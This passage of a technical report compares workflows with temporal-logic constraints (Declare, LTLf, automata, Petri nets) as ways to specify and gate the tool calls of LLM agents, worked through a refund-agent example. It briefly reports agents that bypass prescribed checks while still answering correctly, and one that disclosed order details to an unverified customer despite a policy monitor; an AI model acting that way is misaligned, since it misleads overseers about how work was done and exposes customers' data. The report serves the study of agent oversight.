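# Temporal constraints and workflows as ways to specify what an AI agent may do

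## Two ways to say what an agent may do

In this report, an AI agent is a large language model (LLM) with access to tools. A tool is a function in other software that the model can invoke, for instance to query a database, make a payment or send an email. The model reads a task and writes a request to use a tool. This request, known as a tool call, consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. The software around the model executes the call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next call. The cycle repeats until the model ends it or it reaches a preset limit. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, first published in December 2024, describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

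Access to tools is also why an agent needs limits. If an agent with a refund tool misreads the refund policy, it can pay out money by mistake, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, counted a system as an agent only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and had write access to a computer.

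An organisation can specify what an agent may do with a workflow or with temporal constraints. A workflow lists the permitted steps and the permitted transitions between them, and anything not listed is forbidden. Temporal constraints are rules about the order or occurrence of actions, such as "no refund before an identity check", and they leave the agent free to do anything that none of them forbids.

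### Traces, and why order matters

Both forms apply to the trace, the finite, ordered list of steps an agent took. Each step is an action, which here nearly always means one tool call. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a language for writing procedural rules for agents, records each step as the tool's name, its arguments, the result and the step's position in the run.

The trace matters even when the organisation mostly wants a correct answer, because a check on the answer alone cannot show how the agent reached it. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs of an agent that answers questions about a body of code. In one run, the agent searches the files, opens the relevant one and answers from what it found. In the other, it gives the same answer from memory without opening any files, a method that fails without warning as soon as the code differs from what the model remembers. The same problem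 occurs in business tasks. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four models a written procedure for vetting business customers and found that, depending on the model, 31 to 49 per cent of correct answers came from runs that bypassed the prescribed checks.

Some rules about an agent's actions can be checked without knowing what the agent did earlier. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark of simulated customer service in which one shop policy sends every refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A program can check a proposed refund against that policy by comparing the call's arguments with the order's payment record. Another policy requires the agent to confirm who the customer is before it does anything else, and checking this one requires a record of what the agent has already done.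 Fetching the details of an order is routine after the customer has identified herself and a data leak before, but the call is the same in both cases. In one test, a customer asked to return a digital camera and supplied an order number. The agent fetched the order and told her its details without establishing who she was, even though DynaGuard, a second language model, was checking the agent's output against written policies.

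Rules can depend on the results of earlier calls as well as on the calls themselves. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a travel-booking example in which company rules require a distance check before any booking, and a distance below 500 kilometres rules out every later flight booking for that route. A check on Toronto–Chicago does not count for Toronto–Montreal. Rules of this kind impose a partial order, which fixes the sequence of some pairs of actions and leaves other pairs open. The agent can still do unrelated things between the distance check and the booking.

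### A refund agent, specified twice

The example here is a customer-service agent with five tools: *verify* confirms the customer's identity, *lookup* fetches the order, *refund* pays money back, *notify* sends the customer a message about the outcome, and *escalate* hands the case to a human colleague. For simplicity, every run concerns one customer and one order, so a trace doesn't need the tools' arguments and is just a list of tool names.

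As a workflow, the organisation's policy is a straight line: verify, lookup, refund, notify. As temporal constraints it consists of three rules:

- **R1**, precedence(verify, refund): a refund may happen only if a verification has happened before it.
- **R2**, response(refund, notify): whenever a refund happens, a notification must happen later.
- **R3**: at most one notification happens in the whole run.

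Each rule has an exact formula in temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually", but the English versions are enough to judge a few complete traces.

| Trace | Workflow | Rules R1 to R3 |
|---|---|---|
| verify, lookup, refund, notify | permitted | permitted |
| verify, lookup, escalate | forbidden | permitted |
| lookup, refund, notify | forbidden | forbidden, because it breaks R1 |

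In the middle trace, the agent looks up an order and then passes the case to a person. This is sensible if, for example, the lookup shows that another department has already disputed the order. The workflow forbids it only because nobody drew an arrow to *escalate*. The rules permit it because the trace contains no refund and no notification, so R1 and R2 don't apply and R3 holds trivially.

A specification of either form is a set of permitted traces. If Σ is the set of the five tools, then Σ* is the set of all finite sequences of them, including the empty one. The workflow builds its set by collecting the sequences that follow the arrows from start to end, and here there is only one. Each rule instead starts with Σ* and removes the traces that violate it. A declarative model is a set of temporal constraints that must all hold together, so it permits the intersection of the sets that the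 single rules permit.

De Giacomo, Dumas and colleagues, in *Declarative Process Modeling in BPMN*, call the workflow reading a "closed world" and the declarative reading an "open world". (BPMN, Business Process Model and Notation, is the standard diagram language for business workflows.) Adding a path to a workflow therefore makes it more permissive, while adding a rule to a declarative model either makes it stricter or leaves what it allows unchanged.

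With five tools there are 625 sequences of exactly four calls. The refund workflow permits one of them, while the declarative rules permit 201. Only twelve of those 201 contain a refund; in the rest the agent verifies, looks things up, escalates or sends its one message. One of the twelve is *verify, refund, refund, notify*. It satisfies all three rules, because the customer is verified, a notification follows both payments and there is only one notification, but the organisation has paid twice. Somebody has to notice this and write a fourth rule. An agent cannot handle a case that was left out of its workflow, whereas it may handle a case badly if the declarative model leaves it out.

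Developers of AI systems use the word "workflow" slightly differently than this report does. Anthropic reserves "agent" for a system in which the model directs its own tool use, and "workflow" for one in which models and tools run along "predefined code paths". By that definition, the refund agent stops being an agent once it follows the straight line. This report still calls it an agent because the model reads the customer's message, fills in the arguments and writes the notification. Staufer and colleagues class 13 of the 30 products in their index as enterprise workflow agents, which vendors typically build as workflow editors with a model acting inside the individual boxes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined workflows in 16 of 20 case studies of deployed agents and, from its interviews, attributed the preference to controllability and human oversight. At the end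 of 2025, then, businesses normally ran agents in a closed world.

### Work too variable to draw

The open-world style predates language-model agents by well over a decade. It comes from research on workflow management systems, the software that routes cases such as insurance claims from one employee to the next, and in particular from the work of Maja Pesic and Wil van der Aalst at Eindhoven University of Technology.

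In 2006, van der Aalst and Pesic used a small example in *DecSerFlow*, their paper on a language for coordinating web services, to show how drawing a workflow can over-specify a requirement. Two activities (the process modeller's word for actions), A and B, may each happen any number of times, but if one happens, the other never may. The permitted runs include the empty run, A, B, A-A and B-B. A designer who has to draw this will normally start with a decision between A and B. This adds a step that was not in the requirement, and the designer must also settle who makes the decision, when, and on what grounds. A temporal constraint only needs to exclude runs in which both A and B occur.

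ConDec, a sister language for work done by people, appeared the same year. In *A Declarative Approach for Flexible Business Processes Management*, Pesic and van der Aalst argued that over-specified models need frequent changes, that each change is slow and costly, and that many companies cannot expect ordinary staff to redraw the models. They modelled the purchase of a book online in both styles. In their flow diagram, the customer orders, the shop accepts or declines, the book and the bill arrive, and the customer pays. The diagram does not allow for an accepted order that never ships, or for a customer who declines to pay for a damaged copy. The constraint version allows for both, and it also lets a customer pay a bill that arrives before the book.

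In *DECLARE* (2007), Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst presented a prototype workflow system in which a modeller picks constraints from ready-made templates, such as precedence and response, and never has to see the underlying logic. Strictly speaking, Declare was the system and ConDec was one of several languages it could support, but the three researchers already used the name Declare for both, and the language has kept it.

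Their running example was a hotel, and it has a gap much like the double refund. One rule requires the hotel to charge the guest's bill whenever the guest checks out, so a guest who leaves without checking out never triggers it. Pesic and colleagues noticed this and called such behaviour "undesired but unavoidable". They reasonably argued that guests do sometimes walk out and that a drawn workflow would only have left that case out. That defence is strong where the rules describe people whom no software can compel, but it is weaker for an AI agent, which can act only through tools that the organisation controls.

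De Giacomo and colleagues grant that the closed world of drawn workflows suits regular, predictable processes with one main way of doing things. They argue for constraints in highly variable work such as patient treatment, product design and the handling of sales leads. In the original paper, Van der Aalst and Pesic had made a broader claim, that their approach applied "in any context where autonomous entities are executing activities", by which they meant organisations, people and groups of people.

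### Framed autonomy

Language-model agents fit that description fairly well, and designers of agent rules have gone back to the older work. Elkoussy and Perez, for example, name Declare as the direct motivation for their language. Business process researchers call the idea "framed autonomy": the agent decides for itself what to do within a frame, which is a set of rules, restrictions and regulations. A 2026 book chapter, *From Constraint-Based Process Modeling to Framed Autonomy*, traces the development of framed autonomy from the original Declare system.

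Two position papers set out the programme. In *Autonomy in Business Process Execution* (October 2025), Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues argued that existing process languages lack the explicit goal and the normative frame that an autonomous agent needs. A process diagram leaves its goal implicit in the result of following it, such as a refunded customer. A normative frame states what the agent is obliged, permitted and forbidden to do, separately from any instructions for doing the work. With both, the agent could plan its own route to the goal and check that route against the norms.

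The refund rules support the point about goals. An agent that does nothing produces the empty trace, which satisfies R1, R2 and R3. The rules keep the agent from refunding strangers, but they don't require it to refund an entitled customer. The workflow does, because its only complete trace contains a refund.

The point about norms is harder to assess, because the 2025 paper puts Declare on the same side as BPMN. It classes both languages as "operational", meaning that they describe the behaviour that accomplishes a business goal. An example in *Agentic Business Process Management*, the March 2026 manifesto by Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, suggests that this classification is too strict. In the example, an agent must reject student assignments that arrive late. An operational specification would have it retrieve the student's name and number, record them in a database and then email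 the student. A normative specification would only prohibit it from deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student, so the agent could send the email before or after updating the database. But that prohibition is nearly equivalent to precedence(inform, delete), an ordinary Declare constraint of the same shape as R1. The manifesto acknowledges that Declare "aligns naturally" with normative requirements. Its only objection is that modellers typically use Declare to restrict execution and not to state obligations, prohibitions or permissions as such.

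An explicit language of norms seems mainly to add a way to treat violations as something other than plain failure. The goal in the 2025 paper is agents that can guarantee compliance and also justify the exceptional case in which they break a rule. Declare already allowed for some violations through optional constraints, which a user could override after a warning. Each was graded from 1 to 10 by how dangerous it was to ignore.

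The manifesto, by eighteen authors from universities and companies including SAP, IBM and Meta, extends the argument to whole organisations. It distinguishes automation, which follows predefined steps exactly, from autonomy, in which an agent chooses how to act within a frame. It also considers groups of agents, where the frame may apply to each agent separately or to the process they carry out together. For example, no agent can check a company-wide spending limit from its own actions alone, so the company may have to divide it into a limit for each agent.

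Both papers present arguments about what to build, and neither tests an agent. They leave open how an organisation should work out its frames and which language it should write them in. Their candidate language is Declare, with notions of obligation and permission added.

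## How a temporal constraint is written and checked

The English wording of R1 to R3 is not exact enough for a program to check. For example, "a notification must happen later" does not specify whether one notification can cover two refunds. The usual solution is to write each rule as a temporal logic formula, then translate the formula into a small machine that reads the trace one action at a time.

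### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Computer scientists adopted it in the 1970s to specify concurrent programs that are meant to run forever, so its formulas describe infinite traces. An agent's trace is finite because its run ends. Researchers in planning and process modelling had applied LTL to finite traces for years without much discussion of the difference. De Giacomo and Vardi analysed the difference in 2013 in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, and the finite version is now called LTLf, the name they used.

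A formula is true or false at a position in a trace. The simplest formula is the name of an action, which is true at the positions where that action happened. *Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022) assumes exactly one action at each position, which suits an agent whose log lists its tool calls one by one. In the operators below, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

- **X φ** (strong next): there is a next position, and φ is true there.
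- **N φ** (weak next): if there is a next position, φ is true there.
- **φ U ψ** (until): ψ is true now or at some later position, and φ is true at every position from now until just before that one.
- **F φ** (eventually): φ is true now or at some later position.
- **G φ** (always): φ is true now and at every later position.
- **φ W ψ** (weak until): either φ U ψ is true, or G φ is.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first position. The empty trace has no first position, so it needs a separate convention. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) defines it as satisfying every "always" formula and no "eventually" formula. Under this convention, an agent that does nothing complies with all three refund rules.

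On an infinite trace every position has a successor, so one "next" operator is enough. On a finite trace the last position has no successor, and the operators X and N differ there: X φ is false and N φ is true, whatever φ is. Suppose a rule requires a notification directly after each refund, and a run ends with a refund. The run violates G(refund → X notify) but satisfies G(refund → N notify), so only the second formula lets an agent stop right after paying. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a four-step trace that separates the two versions in the same way.

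Formulas about endless repetition change meaning more drastically. On an infinite trace, G F notify means that at every point in the run, another notification is still to come. On a finite trace it means only that the last action is a notification, because at the last position "eventually" can refer only to that position. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that F G notify, which has a different meaning on infinite traces, is equivalent to G F notify on finite ones. Nesting the two operators directly is therefore pointless in LTLf, but nesting them with an implication in between, as R2 does, remains useful.

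A finite trace can also make a rule shorter. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues give the example of a philosopher who must eat her ice cream before it melts if she wants it. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, the whole rule is G(wants → F eats). Ordinary LTL needs an extra proposition for "melted" and clauses requiring the ice cream to melt at some point, stay melted, and be eaten before it melts. R2 benefits in the same way, since "eventually notify" already means "before the run ends".

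### The refund rules and the Declare templates

In this notation the three rules are:

- **R1**: (¬refund) W verify
- **R2**: G(refund → F notify)
- **R3**: G(notify → ¬X F notify)

R1 forbids refunds before the first verification, and forbids them altogether if no verification ever happens. It needs the weak until because the ordinary one would require a verification in every run, so an agent that only answered a question about opening hours would break the rule. Under R2, one notification is enough for both refunds in *verify, refund, refund, notify*, because the formula F notify is true at each of them. R3 needs the X because "eventually" includes the present. Without it, the rule would be G(notify → ¬F notify), which forbids notifications entirely.

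Declare's templates are formulas of this kind with blanks for the actions. Di Ciccio and Montali list eighteen that are typical in process mining. The table gives the main ones, where *a*, *b* and *c* stand for different actions.

| Template | Plain meaning | Formula | A trace that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| existence(a) | a happens at least once | F a | b, c |
| absence(a) | a never happens | ¬F a | b, a |
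| at most one(a) | a happens no more than once | G(a → ¬X F a) | a, b, a |
| precedence(a, b) | b may happen only if a has happened before it | (¬b) W a | b |
| response(a, b) | whenever a happens, b must happen later | G(a → F b) | a |
| succession(a, b) | precedence(a, b) and response(a, b) both hold | ((¬b) W a) ∧ G(a → F b) | b, a |
| chain response(a, b) | whenever a happens, b must be the very next action | G(a → X b) | a, c, b |
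| not co-existence(a, b) | a and b never both happen in one run | ¬(F a ∧ F b) | b, c, a |
| negative response(a, b) | once a has happened, b may no longer happen | G(a → ¬F b) | a, c, b |

R1 is precedence(verify, refund), R2 is response(refund, notify) and R3 is at most one(notify). Precedence also has a backward-looking form, G(b → O a), where O ("once") means "now or at some earlier position". The two forms permit the same traces, but the backward form is closer to practice, where a checker looks through the log whenever the agent proposes a refund.

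Template names are less reliable than formulas. The rule "at most once" is called "absence 2" in the 2020 monitoring paper and "max" in *Understanding Declare models* (Haisjackl, Barba and colleagues, 2014). *Time to Reason* (2026) lists G(a → X b) as "chain succession", but Di Ciccio and Montali use that name for a stricter rule, which also allows b only directly after a. Printed formulas need checking too. The monitoring paper has a rule that customers get a ticket only after paying, but its formula, (¬get U pay) ∨ ¬F pay, has the wrong action at the end. As written, it lets a customer who never pays collect a ticket.

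### From a formula to an automaton

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each state and action. It accepts a trace if the last action leaves it in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula, so once the automaton is built, checking the formula takes one table lookup per action.

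De Giacomo and colleagues give a direct procedure for building it. Each state is a list of the formulas that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. For R2, the procedure goes as follows.

1. At the start the list contains only R2.
2. Any action except a refund leaves the list as it is. A refund adds F notify, which creates a second state.
3. In the second state a notification removes F notify and leads back to the start. Any other action, including another refund, changes nothing.
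4. A state is accepting if an empty remainder would satisfy everything on its list. An empty remainder satisfies R2, which is an "always" formula, but it does not satisfy F notify.

There are no further lists, so the automaton has two states. The start state, *clear*, is accepting, and the other, *owing*, is not. A refund moves the automaton from clear to owing, a notification moves it back, and in every other case the state stays the same.

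The trace *verify, refund, notify, refund* violates R2. The verification leaves the automaton in the clear state, the first refund moves it to owing, the notification moves it back to clear, and the second refund moves it to owing again. The trace ends there, and owing is not an accepting state. If the agent had stopped after the notification, the automaton would have accepted the trace.

R2 is an easy case. For other formulas, the procedure can produce an automaton with several possible next states for the same action. A standard conversion then removes the ambiguity.

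### One automaton for all the rules

The automaton for R1 has three states: unverified, verified, and a trap entered when a refund occurs before any verification. The automaton for R3 also has three states: no notification, one notification, and a trap for more than one. To check the rules together, a program can combine the three automata into a product automaton. Each state of the product consists of one state from each automaton, and it is accepting only if all three of those states are accepting. Every action updates all three at once. The product therefore accepts the traces that satisfy every rule, which are the traces the declarative model allows by definition.

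There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. Many of them treat all future actions alike, and after merging these only five states remain:

- **Start** (accepting). A verification leads to Verified, a notification to Closed and a refund to Dead.
- **Verified** (accepting). A refund leads to Owing and a notification to Closed.
- **Owing** (not accepting). A notification leads to Closed.
- **Closed** (accepting). A refund or another notification leads to Dead.
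- **Dead** (not accepting). Nothing leads out of it.

Any action not mentioned leaves the state unchanged. The accepted paths of length four are the 201 permitted traces counted earlier.

A refund leads from Closed to Dead even though no single rule forbids refunds after a notification. R2 would require a second notification after the refund, and R3 doesn't allow one. Process modellers call this a hidden dependency, a restriction that follows from several constraints together but is stated in none of them.

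### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

A check made while the agent is still working has only a prefix of the trace, and it has to allow for what may still happen. De Giacomo and colleagues take over four verdicts from runtime verification, the study of checking programs as they run. A rule is

- **permanently satisfied** if the prefix satisfies it and so does every continuation,
- **temporarily satisfied** if the prefix satisfies it but some continuation violates it,
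- **temporarily violated** if the prefix violates it but some continuation satisfies it,
- **permanently violated** if the prefix violates it and so does every continuation.

The automaton's state after any prefix of a run determines exactly one of four verdicts. An accepting state means permanent satisfaction if every state reachable from it is also accepting, and temporary satisfaction otherwise. A non-accepting state means a temporary violation if an accepting state is reachable from it, and a permanent violation otherwise. A program can label all the states with their verdicts in advance. When the run ends, temporary satisfaction counts as compliance and a temporary violation as a breach.

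Here are the verdicts for the same trace as before.

| Latest action | R1 | R2 | R3 | All rules jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| verify | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| refund | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated |
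| notify | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| refund | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated |

R1 is settled after one action, so a program can stop checking it. R2 is never settled while the run continues, because another refund or notification could always follow. Haisjackl and colleagues use only three verdicts, with a single "valid" for both kinds of satisfaction. This is simpler, but it doesn't distinguish R1, which no longer needs checking, from R2, which still does.

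The last row shows why the joint automaton is needed. After the second refund, each rule can still be satisfied on its own, but they can't all be satisfied together, because stopping breaks R2 and sending another notification breaks R3. By then the money has gone out. The three separate automata don't detect the conflict before the refund, but the joint automaton does, because its Closed state has an arrow to Dead for that action.

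This matters for a gate, a check between the agent and its tools that decides whether a proposed call goes ahead. In AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez add the proposed call to the prefix and let it through unless it definitively violates an enforceable constraint. They wait until after the run to check constraints that require something to happen eventually. A gate that checks each constraint separately in this way would let the second refund through.

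De Giacomo and colleagues describe a similar case in a ticket-booking process. A customer who pays must later collect the ticket, and nobody may both collect a ticket and cancel. In their trace, the customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels. The cancellation doesn't change the verdict on any single rule, but the joint verdict immediately becomes a permanent violation. Their monitor runs the joint automaton alongside a separate one for each rule, because the joint automaton detects the violation early and the separate ones track the status of each rule. Di Ciccio and Montali note that the separate automata are enough for a finished trace.

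### Binding rules to arguments

Everything so far assumes that each run concerns one customer and one order. Suppose instead that the agent serves Anne and Bob in the same run, verifies Anne, and then refunds Bob. Without the arguments, the trace is just *verify, refund*. The first action permanently satisfies R1, so one successful identity check allows refunds to everybody.

Di Ciccio and Montali describe the same failure in an ordering process where a shop may close an order only if its owner has already signed a privacy form. Anne signs before the shop closes her order, but Bob signs after it closes his. Bob's trace on its own breaks precedence(sign, close). If the two orders later go into one shipment and the shop merges their traces, the merged trace satisfies the constraint because Anne's signature comes before both closings.

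Bare names can also make a rule too strict. R3 allows one notification per run, so an agent that has told Anne about her refund cannot tell Bob about his. After Anne's notification, the joint automaton is in Closed and blocks Bob's refund as well. A bare name also leaves out the result of a call, so a call to *verify* that returns "identity not confirmed" still satisfies R1 as written.

If the organisation knew all its customers in advance, it could invent separate actions such as *verify-Anne* and *verify-Bob* and copy each rule for every customer. Usually it doesn't. First-order extensions of temporal logic get the same effect by giving actions arguments and adding the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). If both tools took a customer *c* as their argument, R1 would become

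∀c: (¬refund(c)) W verify(c, ok)

where "ok" is the result of a successful check. In practice a refund tool is more likely to take an order number, and only the result of *lookup* connects the order to a customer. The backward-looking form can express this:

G ∀o (refund(o) → ∃c (O lookup(o, c) ∧ O verify(c, ok)))

Before the agent refunds an order *o*, a lookup must have returned some customer *c* as the owner of *o*, and a verification of *c* must have succeeded. This version is stricter than the original R1 in that it requires the lookup. R2 and R3 can also apply to each order separately, as can the missing fourth rule, which allows at most one refund per order. That rule prevents the double payment but still lets the agent refund two different orders.

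Process modellers have extended the Declare templates along these lines. In *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015), precedence(a, b) has the form

G(∀x ((b ∧ φ(x)) → O_I (a ∧ ∃y ψ(x, y))))

Here *x* stands for the data of b and *y* for the data of a. The condition φ limits which cases the rule covers, ψ links the data of the two actions, and the subscript I is a time window. For example, the formula could require every refund above 50 euros to come within half an hour after a verification of the same customer.

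Di Ciccio and Montali use six short traces, each containing one payment, to show how much the first condition can matter. The unconditional rule response(pay, check) fails in three of them, where the payments are 20, 50 and 90 euros. When the rule applies only to payments of 100 euros or more, it holds in all six.

To check a quantified rule, AgentLTL first extracts a finite list of values from the trace, such as all the customers who appear in it. It then puts each value into the formula and checks the resulting formulas independently. For the simple version of R1, this means one check for Anne and one for Bob. The formulas can test a call's arguments and its result, and developers can add their own tests as ordinary functions. Elkoussy and Perez use one such function to require that every file path, identifier and number in an agent's answer appear in the output of some tool. A similar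 rule could stop a refund agent from inventing an order number.

This works because the log is finite and its values are known. Reasoning about future actions is harder, because they may involve customers and amounts that are not yet in the log. Di Ciccio and Montali warn that combining data with time quickly makes reasoning undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. A violation is permanent only if every possible continuation also violates the constraint, so a checker cannot always recognise one when data conditions are unrestricted. Practical tools limit what the conditions may contain.

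Conditions on the arguments of a single proposed call are easier to handle, and a constraint solver can help. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) takes a formula with unknown numbers, strings or other values and determines whether any values make it true. The history is fixed when the check runs, so each "once" in a rule reduces to a choice among recorded actions. Suppose the log contains a successful verification of Anne and a single lookup, which returned order 17, its owner Anne and a total of 100 euros, and company policy caps a refund at the order's total. For the next refund, of an amount *m* on an order *o*, the rules reduce to o = 17 and m ≤ 100. If the agent proposes to refund 120 euros on order 17, the solver finds the combination unsatisfiable, and the gate can block the call.

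When every argument is filled in, an ordinary comparison would work just as well. The solver is more useful when some arguments are still open, because it can determine whether any permitted refund exists and produce an example. Elkoussy and Perez cite a 2026 system by Winston and colleagues that compiles policies into SMT-LIB, the common input language of these solvers. They say it is one of several enforcement systems that offer only limited reasoning about the order of actions over many steps. A solver that checks one call at a time can enforce R1 if it has the log, but it cannot enforce R2, because the notification has not happened yet when the refund is checked.

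## What each form can express, and how large it gets

Workflows and declarative models both describe sets of permitted traces. We can compare them by which sets they can describe, how long the descriptions get, and how closely the sets match what the organisation meant. For everyday rules, the two forms differ little in what they can describe, but much more in length and in the mistakes people tend to make with them.

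### Rules that require counting

A set of traces is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the traces in it. Regular expressions describe the same sets by combining actions through choice, sequence and the star, which stands for any number of repetitions. LTLf can describe only some of these sets. De Giacomo and Vardi recall older results showing that its formulas describe exactly the star-free sets, which can be written without the star if the expression may use "everything except" instead. First-order logic, whose quantifiers range over the positions of a trace, also describes exactly the star-free sets. Monadic second-order logic adds quantifiers over sets of positions and can describe every regular set.

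LTLf cannot express the rule "the run contains an even number of approvals". An organisation might want this rule if two people must sign off every refund and the log records each signature as *approve*. An automaton can express it with two states, even and odd, and each approval switches between them. LTLf cannot because every LTLf formula has some number of consecutive approvals beyond which one more no longer changes the verdict, while under the even-number rule every extra approval changes it.

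De Giacomo and Vardi closed the gap with linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside temporal formulas. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace, starting here, matches the expression ρ, and that φ is true where the stretch ends. With *o* for any action other than an approval, the even-number rule is

`⟨(o*; approve; o*; approve)*; o*⟩ end`

where the semicolon means "followed by" and *end* is true only once the trace is over. The extra power does not make reasoning harder in the worst case. Smith and Vardi (2025), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, restate that checking whether a formula is satisfiable belongs to the same complexity class for both logics. Plain regular expressions are as powerful as LDLf, but they have no direct way to write "and" or "not", which a list of rules needs constantly.

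A more detailed log often removes the need for LDLf. If the log records *first approval* and *second approval* as different events, the organisation can require that the two alternate, beginning with a first and ending with a second. LTLf can express this rule, which ensures that the total number of approvals is even.

No finite automaton can check the rule "never more refunds than approvals so far", so LDLf cannot express it either. Suppose an automaton with n states could check it. The n + 1 runs consisting of 0, 1, 2, ..., n approvals must include two that end in the same state. Say these are the runs with three and five approvals. The automaton's behavior from then on is the same for both. It must accept five refunds after five approvals, so it also accepts five refunds after three, which breaks the rule.

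A Petri net, a standard mathematical model for workflow diagrams, can express the refund rule. It consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which stand for actions. A transition can fire only if every place with an arrow to that transition holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place that the transition's arrows lead to. The refund rule needs a single place. Each approval adds a token to it, and each refund removes one. The number of tokens has no upper limit, so the net has infinitely many states. Workflow designers usually prefer safe nets, in which no place ever holds more than one token. A safe net has finitely many states, so it cannot express the rule either.

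This limit rarely matters for an agent. If at most ten approvals can be outstanding at once, an automaton with eleven counting states and a trap state is enough, and a gate written in ordinary code can just store the count. The organisation probably also wants each refund to follow an approval for the same order, which a count doesn't check. A rule that takes the order number as an argument can express this without counting.

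### Translating rules into drawings and back

Prescher, Di Ciccio and Mendling (2014) proved in *From Declarative Processes to Imperative Models* that every Declare model has an equivalent workflow, in the form of a safe Petri net that permits the same behaviour. Their procedure writes each constraint as a regular expression, intersects the expressions, converts the result into an automaton, and derives the places of the net from groups of the automaton's states. The same action often appears on several transitions. De Giacomo and colleagues point out in their paper on BPMN that the result can get large. For one model with four activities and seven constraints, the automaton had 10 states and 24 arcs, and the net had 25 transitions, 13 places and more than 40 arcs.

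The size of a single automaton can grow exponentially with the number of rules it enforces. For example, k response rules can cover separate pairs of actions, such as "every refund needs a later notification" and "every opened file needs a later close". At any point, the second action in each pair is either still due or not, independently of the other pairs. The automaton needs a different state for each combination, which makes 2^k states. No two of these states can be merged, because some sequence of further actions would satisfy all the rules from one state but not from the other. Ten rules need 1,024 states, and twenty need more than a million.

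A flowchart with one current position grows in the same way, but a diagram with parallel branches need not. Prescher and colleagues give the example of n activities that must each happen once, in any order. An automaton for them has 2^n states and n × 2^(n−1) transitions. For ten activities, that is 1,024 states and 5,120 transitions, covering 3,628,800 possible orders, whereas a Petri net needs only ten parallel branches. Ten separate response pairs can likewise run as ten small parallel branches. A gate can do the same by running ten two-state automata, which takes ten bits of memory. The difficulty returns when rules share actions, because the branches must then be coordinated.

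Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues (2018) argue in *Declarative Approaches for Compliance by Design*, as van der Aalst and Pesic do, that when two activities exclude each other, a modeller can draw the rule only as a detailed strategy. Workflows still have the power to express the rule, because an exact drawing exists, with separate regions for runs that have contained neither activity, only the first, or only the second.

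De Giacomo and colleagues proposed BPMN-D, an extension of BPMN, as a more readable target for the translation. Its boxes and arrows can carry sets of actions, so one arrow can mean "go on to the next box, with any number of lookups and escalations in between". The translation turns each state of the automaton into an arrow and each change of state into a box. R1 to R3 produce five boxes: one *verify*, one *refund* and three *notify*, because the notification can come before any verification, after a verification, or after a refund. The diagram is bulkier than the three rules, but it shows the hidden dependency, since no path leads from a notification to a refund. The translation does not produce parallel branches, so its diagrams grow with the automaton.

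In the other direction, a rigid sequence takes more effort to write as rules than to draw. The refund workflow is one line of four boxes. To permit exactly that trace, a modeller can combine six Declare constraints:

- The first action is *verify*.
- Three chain successions tie *lookup* directly to *verify*, *refund* to *lookup*, and *notify* to *refund*.
- The last action is *notify*.
- *Verify* happens at most once; otherwise the agent could go through the whole line twice.

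A line of n boxes takes n + 2 such constraints, which is tedious but not explosive.

*From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact translation that also handles choices, loops and parallel branches. It applies to Petri nets with one start place and one end place, if the net is safe, every run can finish cleanly and no action is unreachable. Each place produces one constraint. For most places this is an *alternate precedence*: an action may take a token from the place only if some action has put one there since the last was taken. The start place produces an "at most one" constraint, and the end place produces a rule about the last action. The specification grows in proportion to the number of arrows in the net. In the paper's tests on twelve nets mined from real logs, translating the largest,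 with 200 transitions and 123 places, took about 12 milliseconds.

The translation has two limits that matter for agents. First, it assumes that the net contains every possible action. Constraints permit any action they don't mention, so if the agent has other tools, each needs an extra rule such as "*escalate* never happens". Second, it treats every box as a separate action, even when two boxes have the same label. A loop through two boxes both labelled *approve* permits only even numbers of approvals, which no LTLf formula over the labels can express. Drawn workflows with repeated labels can therefore express slightly more than LTLf.

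Translating a workflow into constraints can help with diagnosis, because each broken constraint corresponds to one place in the diagram. Barbaro and colleagues mined a net from 975 building-permit cases in a Dutch municipality and turned it into 129 constraints, of which 77 were violated by at least one case. In three cases, for example, officials set a decision status without either of the two steps that should come first.

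Operators about the past, such as the "once" in the backward-looking form of R1, do not let LTLf express anything more, but Roveri and colleagues note that they can make specifications exponentially shorter.

### Traces that nobody meant to permit

Suppose a run contains *verify*, *lookup*, *refund* and *notify* exactly once each. There are 24 possible orders, and the workflow permits one of them. R1 and R2 put the verification before the refund and the refund before the notification, but they leave the lookup free, so they permit four:

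| Order | What happens |
|---|---|
| verify, lookup, refund, notify | the workflow's own order |
| lookup, verify, refund, notify | the agent fetches the order before it knows who is asking |
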